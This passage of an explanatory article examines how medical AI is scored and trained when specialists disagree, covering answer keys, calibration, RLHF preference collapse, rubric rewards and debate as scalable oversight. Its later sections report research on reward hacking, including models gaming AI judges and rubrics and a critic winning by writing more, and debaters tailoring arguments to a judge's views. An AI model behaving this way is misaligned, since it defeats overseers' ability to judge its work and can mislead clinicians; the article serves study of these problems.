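| | 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 3 |

Across all nine findings, the three radiologists averaged 95% where the five had been unanimous and 63% where the five had split three to two, close to the 60% the formula predicts. The formula was less accurate for support devices on X-rays where the five had split four to one. It predicts 80%, but the three radiologists scored 90%. One of the five may have overlooked a tube, which wouldn't give every later reader a one-in-five chance of missing it.

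The gap between people and models was generally smallest on the most disputed X-rays, though it didn't shrink steadily for every finding. A test on only the 50 most disputed X-rays for support devices would have made Gemini 3 look almost as good as the radiologists. Disputed cases also made the models harder to rank. The older Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on X-rays with a 3–2 split but worse on the unanimous ones.

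One of the paper's most striking comparisons, on detecting enlarged hearts, depends on very few positive cases. The radiologists' overall F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66, but on the unanimous X-rays the scores were 0.70 and 0.35. Only six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 found about four of the six and raised about 13 false alarms, so a few different answers would have changed its F1 a lot.

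F1 depends on how common a finding is. If a share m of the images is positive, the expected F1 under the coin model is 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p). An expert who matches the key 90% of the time would have an expected F1 of 0.90 if half the images were positive, but only 0.15 if 1% were.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of cases, the number of readers and the share of positives. This requires more than two readings per case, which is all that most of HealthBench has. Even five readings give only a rough estimate of agreement. Five people choosing between two answers can't split more evenly than three to two, so an image that divides the whole profession equally will look slightly less disputed than it is.

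The unanimous cases are the best test of whether a model recognises what specialists clearly recognise. But a developer who reported only those would leave out the cases where doctors are most likely to want help, so evaluators still need a way to score the rest.

### Giving the expert the same test as the model

Researchers often compare a model with experts who helped make the key, which gives the experts an advantage. Suppose three experts each answer "moderate" with probability 0.6 and "mild" with probability 0.4, independently, and their majority answer becomes the key. Each of them will match the key 76% of the time, because their own vote helps decide it. A fourth expert who answers independently with the same probabilities will match it only 53% of the time. A model as good as the fourth expert would look 23 points worse than the panel's members.

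Leaving one expert out removes this advantage. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used 78 cases from SCIN, a collection of photographs that people took of their own skin problems. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three diagnoses per case. Dolphin and Knowles held out one dermatologist at a time and scored that person against the other two. They scored three fairly cheap AI models against the same two dermatologists, and let each model list only as many diagnoses as the held-out dermatologist had. This gave 234 comparisons for each model.

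| What counts as a match | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis that either peer listed | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First choice is a diagnosis that either peer listed | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis that both peers listed | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First choice is the peers' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

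On the last measure, Gemini 3 Flash beat the dermatologists by 68 matches to 67. Calling this expert performance would be misleading without adding that the dermatologists matched their colleagues less than a third of the time. On the most lenient measure, which dermatologists met much more often, the model was six points behind them.

SCIN's public files don't record which dermatologist gave which diagnosis. Dolphin and Knowles could work this out for only 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists had judged clear enough to diagnose, and those 78 were harder than average. Dolphin and Knowles also had to match the models' wording to SCIN's list of conditions. They counted about a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnoses as wrong because they matched nothing on the list. Often these diagnoses were more specific than the listed conditions, so part of the model's low score may be due to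 its wording.

Leaving an expert out makes the comparison fairer, but a model that always predicts the majority can still beat every held-out expert.

### Repeating the test with another key

Evaluators can also check whether a result holds under a different reference standard. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to do this with prostate biopsies. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1 to 5 by how abnormal the tissue looks, and their agreement, measured by kappa, ranges from 0.30 to 0.70.

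The plan covers slides from laboratories in several countries, where different pathologists supplied the original grades. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) notes that AI models often do worse on slides from an unfamiliar laboratory. The laboratory may have stained or scanned the tissue differently, or its pathologists may grade differently. To separate these explanations, one lead pathologist regraded between 41 and 72 slides from each of nine collections. If the AI agrees with the lead pathologist equally well everywhere but agrees with the local pathologists only at some sites, the local grading is probably responsible.

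However, the same lead pathologist was the only reader of the 36,848 slides in the largest collection used in development, so the AI may have learned this person's habits. Close agreement with the pathologist would be good evidence that the AI can handle slides from new laboratories, but weaker evidence that its grades are right.

Mulliqi and colleagues also plan to treat the AI as one more member of several panels, the largest of which had 23 pathologists. They need no answer key for this, because they will compare the AI's average agreement with the pathologists to the pathologists' average agreement with one another.

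Experienced pathologists will also re-examine slides where the AI seems to have made a serious error, such as calling a slide benign when the key lists cancer of grade 2 or higher. They won't see the key or the AI's answer. This should catch typing mistakes and mixed-up slides, but it will mostly favour the AI, like the selective adjudication in some of the eye-image studies.

The most useful check on what counts as a false positive involves slides that pathologists called "borderline", a label they could use for two features linked to a worse outlook, a sieve-like growth pattern and cancer around the nerves. The main analysis counts borderline slides as negative, so an AI that reports the feature on one of them gets a false positive. Mulliqi and colleagues will repeat the analysis without these slides and count how many of the false positives were borderline. If many were, the AI will often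 have reported a feature whose presence was unclear, rather than one that no pathologist could see.

### Keeping the experts' range of answers

An answer key can contain more than one answer per case. For endometriosis, *The problem with the ‘truth’* suggests that if three radiologists interpret a sign on an ultrasound scan differently, the label could record the distribution of their opinions.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this on photographs of skin problems with 419 possible diagnoses. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each case. The usual method gives each doctor's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adds up the weights for each condition and uses the one with the highest total as the key. Another group of dermatologists would have produced different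 totals, so Stutz and colleagues simulated 1,000 plausible sets of weights for each case and counted how often the model's list included the condition with the highest weight.

In one case, five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. The two sometimes swapped places at the top of the ranking. One model's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, while another model suggested both. The first model was correct in 70% of the simulations under one statistical method and 52% under another, and the second was correct in at least 99% under both. If the key had listed only hemangioma, the two models would have got the same mark, even though the first had left out melanoma.

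In at least a quarter of cases, the top condition was far from certain. A model's overall accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable simulations, which could reverse the ranking of two similar models. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. An evaluator therefore has to decide which cases were high-risk before counting how many of them a model misses.

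The results depend on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues had no good way to measure how much trust was warranted, so they reported results for a range of assumptions. Their method also treats the dermatologists' opinions on a case as independent. If the dermatologists share a diagnostic habit, the simulations will make the answer key look more certain than it is.

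### Scoring probabilities

If the key can record that experts are split, the evaluator can ask the model for a probability instead of a single grade. The evaluator then needs a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report what they believe.

The Brier score is a common example. If a model forecasts "moderate" with probability f, its penalty is (1 − f)² when the answer turns out to be "moderate" and f² when it does not. Suppose the evaluator picks one expert at random and uses that expert's answer. If a share q of experts answers "moderate", the expected penalty is

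q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

No forecaster can avoid the q(1 − q) term, which comes from the experts' disagreement. The other term is zero only if the forecast equals q. If the experts split three to two, q is 0.6, and a forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24. The table also shows the result of scoring against the majority answer instead.

| Forecast for "moderate" | Expected penalty, one expert's answer | Penalty, majority answer |
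|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the answer key is the majority answer, a model scores best by giving that answer a probability of 1.0, so even a proper scoring rule rewards it for leaving out the disagreement among experts.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the true probability were 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 would receive an average penalty of 0.48 and a forecast of 1.0 only 0.40, so a model would score better by exaggerating its confidence.

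Elangovan and colleagues doubt that recording the distribution of answers solves their problem, and the table partly supports them. An expert who correctly forecasts a three-to-two split gets a Brier score only 0.01 better than someone who answers 0.5 every time, and detecting that difference would take a great many disputed images. Overconfidence is easy to detect with the Brier score.

### Calibration against whom?

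A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. On disputed cases, whether a model is calibrated depends on how the answer key was made. Suppose a model gives the majority answer with complete confidence on 100 images that each split the experts three to two. All 100 answers match a key made from the majority answers, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If the key instead used one randomly chosen expert's answer for each image, only about 60 would match, and the model would be badly overconfident.

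Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that a standard correction can widen the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on individual labels, even though a developer who checks only the majority labels would see an improvement. The correction, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its preferred answers. They tested it on artificial data in which the labels were certain for two groups of cases and split 70–30 for a third. Fitting it to the majority labels reduced the average gap from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against individual labels.

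The remedy may not need many experts per case. Tao and colleagues tested temperature scaling on small photographs of animals and vehicles, each with about 51 human labels. Fitting it to the majority labels left an average gap of 4.3%. Fitting it to the full range of labels left a gap of only 1.5%, as did fitting it to one randomly chosen label per photograph. For a hospital, this would mean that one doctor's label per image could be enough to correct a model's overall confidence, provided the labels came from a mixture of doctors. If the same doctor read every image, the model would be calibrated to that doctor.

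Their medical evidence is weaker. They had no individual readings for the skin photographs in ISIC 2019, so they simulated nine dermatologists per image. The simulated doctors' disagreement depended only on the official diagnosis, so an obvious melanoma was as likely to divide them as an unclear one. The results don't show how well the method would work on images that real dermatologists dispute.

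Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. Dolphin and Knowles had their models rate their own confidence from one to five, and found that the ratings were too high and at most weakly related to the difficulty of the cases.

A model can be perfectly calibrated to expert opinion and still be wrong, because the experts can be wrong. The dermatologists who reviewed the difficult skin photographs mistook some melanomas for ordinary moles. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would make the same mistakes with the same confidence. When a biopsy or the patient's later health can establish the diagnosis, evaluators should score the model's forecast of the diagnosis separately from its forecast of what experts would say.

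The two forecasts also mean different things to a patient. "60% moderate" could mean that there is a 60% chance that something is true of the bowel, or that 60% of gastroenterologists would use the word "moderate". A model's output should make clear which meaning is intended.

A calibrated model can also be useless. If experts unanimously grade 60 images "moderate" and 40 "mild", a model that gives every image a 0.6 probability of being "moderate" is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the images apart. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24, compared with 0 for a model that tells them apart perfectly. Evaluators should therefore report a proper score as well as calibration.

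### Does right-or-wrong grading encourage guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary tests encourage models to make things up. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing a stranger's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. If two models are otherwise alike, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough, so they want the makers of the main tests to stop penalizing uncertainty in their scoring.

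One way to score a model is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and not answering scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. This works well for birthdays because Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and a date of birth clearly belongs in one group or the other.

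The colitis image that split five gastroenterologists three to two is harder to fit into this scheme. If the key comes from one randomly chosen expert, a model that answers "moderate" has a 60% chance of matching it. With a three-point deduction for a wrong answer, its expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6, so it should answer "I don't know". But the model may be able to predict exactly how specialists read such images, and "I don't know" would hide that. If the key is the majority answer, a model that can predict the majority earns full marks by answering "moderate" without a hedge. Deducting points for wrong answers then penalizes any model that gives the two dissenting specialists' answer, and doesn't reward other models for mentioning the dissent.

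Neither key gives extra credit for the most informative answer, which is that about three in five specialists would grade the image "moderate" and the rest "mild". An evaluator could reward that answer by asking the model for probabilities and using the Brier score to compare them with each specialist's reading. Penalties for wrong guesses would still suit questions with a settled answer, such as whether anyone took a biopsy.

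## What does a model learn from experts who disagree?

Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between answers. When experts split three to two, the usual training method can produce a model that gives the majority's answer nearly every time.

### How 60% becomes 98%

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers to the same question. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores an answer to a question, and then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher.

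Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose two reports on a colitis image are identical except that report A grades the inflammation as moderate and report B grades it as mild. If 60% of gastroenterologists prefer A, the score difference that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The 60% can still be calculated from that difference.

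The trouble comes in the second step. A chat model trained only to get high scores may end up with strange answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. The best possible result of this training has a simple form:

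new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

The table applies it to the difference of 0.405.

| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 94% |

RLHF reproduces the experts' split only if β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1 and the starting model favours neither answer. With a β of 0.1, even a 51–49 split among the experts becomes 60–40 in the model, and wider splits can become nearly unanimous. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, a 51% majority gets 100% of the answers. They call this "preference collapse". Developers can soften the effect by stopping the training early, but the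 training still moves the model towards the wrong split.

Starting models usually favour one answer. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, one answer was often far more probable than the other, possibly because longer texts are less probable. For free text, the starting model's initial probabilities may therefore matter as much as the experts' votes.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the trained model gives A exactly 60% of the time. Applied to all answers, the bonus made one of the two models produce very unnatural text, so they restricted it to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the chat model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% to 41%.

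In medicine, this solves only part of the problem. A model that answers "moderate" 60% of the time and "mild" 40% of the time matches the profession overall, but each patient still gets a single grade with no sign that experts disagree. Two patients with identical images could get different grades by chance.

### Divided doctors and consistent models

Medical models give very uniform answers to questions that divide doctors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. One is whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the 25 US physicians who answered chose the same recommendation. A typical split was about 18 to 7.

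The researchers also asked each of 12 language models about every dilemma ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas. The models were no more likely to vary their answers on the dilemmas that divided the physicians most. They usually mentioned considerations on both sides in their explanations, but then made the same recommendation every time.

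Chandak and colleagues didn't test the models before preference training, so these results don't show that the training caused the uniformity. Each physician answered only once, and a physician with firm views might be as consistent as a model over ten attempts. But patients who see different doctors will encounter both views, while those who ask the same model will probably all get the same one.

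Some models also differed from the doctors in what they prioritized. Four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave respect for the patient's wishes an estimated 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These estimates depend on how physicians labelled the values at stake in each dilemma. When other physicians relabelled the values, the top priority changed for half of the 12 models, although GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 remained among the furthest from the physicians.

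### Two firm camps or a mildly unsure profession?

A score difference of 0.405 doesn't show why the gastroenterologists disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an anonymous vote share can't show this, however many people vote. At least three very different groups would choose report A 60% of the time:

- Everyone is mildly unsure, and each expert picks A with a probability of 0.6 on any given day.
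- There are two firm camps. 60% of the experts always pick A and 40% always pick B.
- Most have no preference. 20% always pick A, and the other 80% think the reports are equally good but have to choose, so they toss a coin.

A developer can tell the groups apart by asking some experts the same question twice and by allowing "no preference" as an answer.

| Group | Choose A | Two experts differ | One expert changes the answer | "No preference", if allowed |
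|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly unsure | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly no preference | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

If experts contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, few of their differences are lasting. This seems true of atypia in breast biopsies, where pathologists agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with one another. The differences were more stable among the eye specialists who each applied a personal cut-off for plus disease. This comparison assumes that experts judge the case afresh the second time, so an expert who remembers their first answer will appear more consistent than they are.

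The distinction affects what the developer should do next. More readings will help if the experts are unsure, but they won't reconcile two camps, and the model may then need to present both views. If most experts have no preference, the developer shouldn't train the model to favour either report. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, but a developer could try it with little effort by repeating questions for a small sample of cases.

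### Majority votes, average ratings and single raters

Many developers train models on only the majority's choice, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the effect in two collections of general chatbot answers, where annotators disagreed about which answer was better in more than 30% of pairs. They trained one reward model on combined ratings from 1 to 5. It scored the answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. For pairs that most annotators considered equal, the gap was 0.86.

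Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each annotator's vote separately. This made the Bradley-Terry models less decisive overall, but small score gaps still didn't identify the disputed pairs. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, these models would have picked the disputed one slightly less than half the time, no better than guessing.

Most of these disagreements came from unclear questions or matters of taste, such as answer length, and only 14% to 24% involved factual or other errors. Medical disagreements probably involve more mistakes, so using the majority label may do less harm there than in general chat. If three doctors disagree because one overlooked a fracture, a majority vote removes the error.

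Average ratings reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which pairwise choices leave out. Suppose answer A omits a warning about a rare but dangerous complication and answer B includes it. 80% of doctors rate A 8 out of 10 and B 7, while the 20% who have seen the complication rate A 2 and B 9. A wins 80% of the comparisons, but B has the higher average rating, 7.4 to 6.8.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why the two methods can differ. A reward model trained on pairwise choices ranks answers by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average rating from such choices. But averages hide disagreement too, since an answer that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that half the doctors rate 1 and half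 rate 9. Averages also give more influence to people who use the ends of the scale.

Having one rater label each item costs little, and it preserves the overall proportions if the developer assigns raters at random. If 60% of raters would label a certain kind of image "moderate", about 600 of 1,000 such images will have that label. But a single label doesn't show whether raters would disagree about the image, and it may be one person's mistake. If each hospital's own doctor labels its images, the model may learn that doctor's habits as if they were a feature of the hospital's patients.

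When each person makes only one comparison, the developer also can't tell whether the raters are indifferent or split into two strongly opposed camps. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell the two situations apart, under certain assumptions about how people choose.

### Reward models with a range of scores

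One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, in which the range represents the influence of "hidden context". This is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they received.

Researchers tested the method on conversations where some annotators had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no record of which instruction applied. In one version, the text of the conversation explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness choices, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 53% when it was trained on both. A developer could use a drop like this to detect that a dataset combines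 different standards.

They also used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model did worse (32.1%) when they ranked answers by average score. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each answer's score range instead, the rate fell to 13.4%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

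A hospital could use the same approach to avoid advice that some doctors consider dangerous. This makes sense for a drug dose, but the approach could also penalize a correct diagnosis because a minority of doctors strongly rejects it.

Zhang and colleagues later improved the method by training models to predict the full pattern of annotators' ratings. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, their models identified the disputed one up to 65% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise choices can't determine how wide the ranges are, because doubling every average score and every range leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

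Their solution adds two quality thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". Suppose expert opinions follow a bell curve, and half of the experts consider an answer good. If 84% consider it at least acceptable, the standard deviation equals the distance between the thresholds. If only 69% do, the standard deviation is twice that distance. The average opinion is the same in both cases, but opinions differ more in the second.

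On one standard test, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1% for models trained on one of the two collections Zhang and colleagues used. On another test, two of the three versions did slightly worse than the ordinary reward model. The thresholds came from AI judges or another reward model, so the ranges may partly reflect those models' outputs. For medical use, several doctors would need to supply the thresholds.

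*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead proposes training several reward models, each representing one coherent point of view. If 60% of gastroenterologists prefer report A to report B, about 60% of the reward models should score A higher. This could suit a profession with two firm camps, because a developer could train a separate chat model on each view. It would make less sense if individual doctors were unsure.

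A model can also be uncertain because it has seen too few similar cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures this separately from disagreement among annotators by comparing the estimates of several networks. The distinction matters because more training data can remove this kind of uncertainty but can't make the annotators agree.

Ordinary training may not teach a model where people disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found only weak to moderate correlations (0.24 to 0.55) between models' uncertainty and human disagreement on two image collections. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) instead trains medical models directly on labels that combine several experts' answers. It uses disagreement to measure how ambiguous a case is, although experts can also disagree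 because one of them made a mistake.

Another proposal, *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), would train models on cases from ordinary work in which clinicians override an AI's advice. It would give more weight to clinicians whom the system estimates to be more capable, with the first estimates based on credentials, experience and specialty. Weighting by skill is reasonable if some clinicians are better at recognising a disease, as the pneumonia study suggests. But if clinicians differ only in where they draw the line between "mild" and "moderate", weighting would just give some of them more say over where the line goes.

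### Rewards from checklists

Developers can also score answers with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain or avoid. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 items for each medical question, based on a reference answer. A rubric makes the grading standard explicit, but it doesn't settle disputes between experts. If the reference answer reflects one side's view, the rubric probably will too. Doctors can also disagree about whether an answer meets an item, as Borgohain and Mariathas found for HealthBench.

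Adding up points creates a further problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its score on detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to test whether an answer made the right decision for the user.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in the text.

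The researchers could see the cause before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers and checked how the rubric score changed. Mentioning a relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain more by adding unexplained items than it lost by leaving out the most important advice.

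Cutting the answers by 42% didn't improve their score on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the main cause. Giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group helped. Together with new rules for serious failures, this raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. An AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, so the exact figures are uncertain. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

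Adding up rubric points could reward a model for recommending everything when experts disagree. If some doctors would prescribe a drug and others would wait, and the rubric rewards both recommendations, an answer that lists both earns more points than one that chooses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that different patterns of met and unmet criteria can also produce the same total. Its method treats the whole pattern as evidence of quality, as examiners do when some questions reveal more about a student than others. The method scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary training, a small gain.

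Another remedy rewards precision as well as coverage, so adding extra material can reduce a model's reward. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), this raised a medical model's win rate from 10.6% to 68.0% in comparisons where the judges didn't use the rubric.

Better criteria may also help. For *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues had physicians check 7,034 examples and correct rubrics drafted by a language model, then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles. A model trained this way scored 33.4% on the hard part of HealthBench, ahead of some much larger models. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that rubric scores can rise while the answers get worse.

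### What should the model answer in a disputed case?

A developer has to decide what kind of answer the training should reward. The table shows three options for the colitis image.

| Training target | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The majority answer | "The inflammation is moderate." | False confidence |
| The spread of expert opinion | "About 60% of specialists would call this moderate and 40% mild." | Imitation of expert error |
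| The dispute and its reasons | "This is between mild and moderate. The blood vessels are faded, but there are few erosions." | Empty hedging |

The majority answer is a reasonable target if the experts disagree because of random slips, and it is convenient when a form allows only one grade. But a model trained on majority answers can't warn a doctor that two in five specialists would disagree. RLHF with a low β would also make even a narrow majority look like a consensus.

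Training on the spread of opinion avoids this, but a model that predicts the spread perfectly will repeat the experts' mistakes, as when the dermatologists took melanomas for ordinary moles. If a biopsy or the patient's later health reveals the correct diagnosis, the developer should train the model on that instead.

The third target is the most useful to a doctor because it helps them decide what to do next. If the experts disagree because the photograph is blurred, the doctor can take another one. If they disagree about where "moderate" begins, a better photograph won't help, but the hospital can state which definition it uses.

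Ordinary preference training may work against answers that describe a dispute among experts. Suppose each gastroenterologist likes to see their own grade stated plainly. The 60% who favour "moderate" will prefer that answer to one that describes the dispute, so the fuller answer loses 60–40 and the second step of training nearly eliminates it. To get the fuller answer, a developer has to ask the experts which answer describes expert opinion more accurately, instead of which grade they agree with.

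Training can reward this kind of answer directly. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) gives a model credit for justifying its answer, for identifying what might cause people to disagree, and for matching its stated confidence to the spread of human labels. The method comes from research on subjective text, so it still needs testing on medical cases.

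A model may learn to add a stock sentence about disagreement to every answer, and AI judges may not catch it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which judges award points for an item when the required information is missing. A judge that checks whether an answer "explains why experts may differ" could give full marks to "experts may differ for various reasons".

Developers can discourage empty hedges by including cases on which experts agree and penalizing the model for reporting a dispute there. They can also test the reasons a model gives for its uncertainty. If it cites missing information or a blurred photograph, they can supply the information or a sharp photograph and check whether the model becomes more certain. A model that hedges just as much afterwards has probably learned the wording of hedges without learning what the experts disagree about.

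## How can a model be overseen when no expert's verdict is final?

Training a model on people's judgements works only as well as those people can judge. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to supervise a model on tasks that its supervisors can't reliably judge unaided. They usually test a method on questions with known answers, which they hide from a weak supervisor, such as a layperson or a small model. The supervisor uses the method to judge a stronger model's work, and the researchers count how often the supervisor was right.

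This test makes sense when an answer exists but the supervisor lacks the skill to find it. For a disputed colitis image, the best answer the researchers can hide is a set of opinions from other gastroenterologists.

### Debate between models

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue for opposing answers while a judge decides which answer is right. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges did better after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that this advantage weakens when judges can read the text themselves. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the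 judge didn't have.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges with a single adviser agreed more often when the adviser was stronger, and became less accurate as a result. Debate seems to protect people better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate moved people towards the facts more effectively than consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser, though the effect depended on what they had believed beforehand.

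In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read the arguments and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but stayed almost unchanged after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Judges who read a debate were still wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for random guessing. A weighted vote of several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%.

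Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When copies of the same model deliberated as a group, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones. A hospital that used such a group as its panel could lose the correct answer during discussion.

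Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler format on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model answered, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. Before using a critic, a hospital could test whether it recognises correct answers better than the judge does, but the test would require cases with known answers.

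Debate can also serve as a training method. Models trained to score well with an AI judge learn to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

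The debate training used no true answers, but Kenton and colleagues needed them to show that it had worked, so they chose mathematics. They also had to limit how much the critic could write, because in early trials it learned to win almost every time by writing more. A hospital without true answers to check against might take such a critic's success as a sign that the model's reports were full of mistakes.

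Debate assumes that only one side is right, but in a disputed case, a model that argues for "mild" and a model that argues for "moderate" may both be defending a reasonable answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) deliberately used moral dilemmas and other questions without a correct answer, so they could measure what swayed the judge but not its accuracy. The second speaker had a significant advantage when the models took turns. Models also tended to choose the side that matched the judge's described opinions over the one they had favoured beforehand. A model told that the gastroenterologist judging the debate grades strictly might likewise argue for the higher grade.

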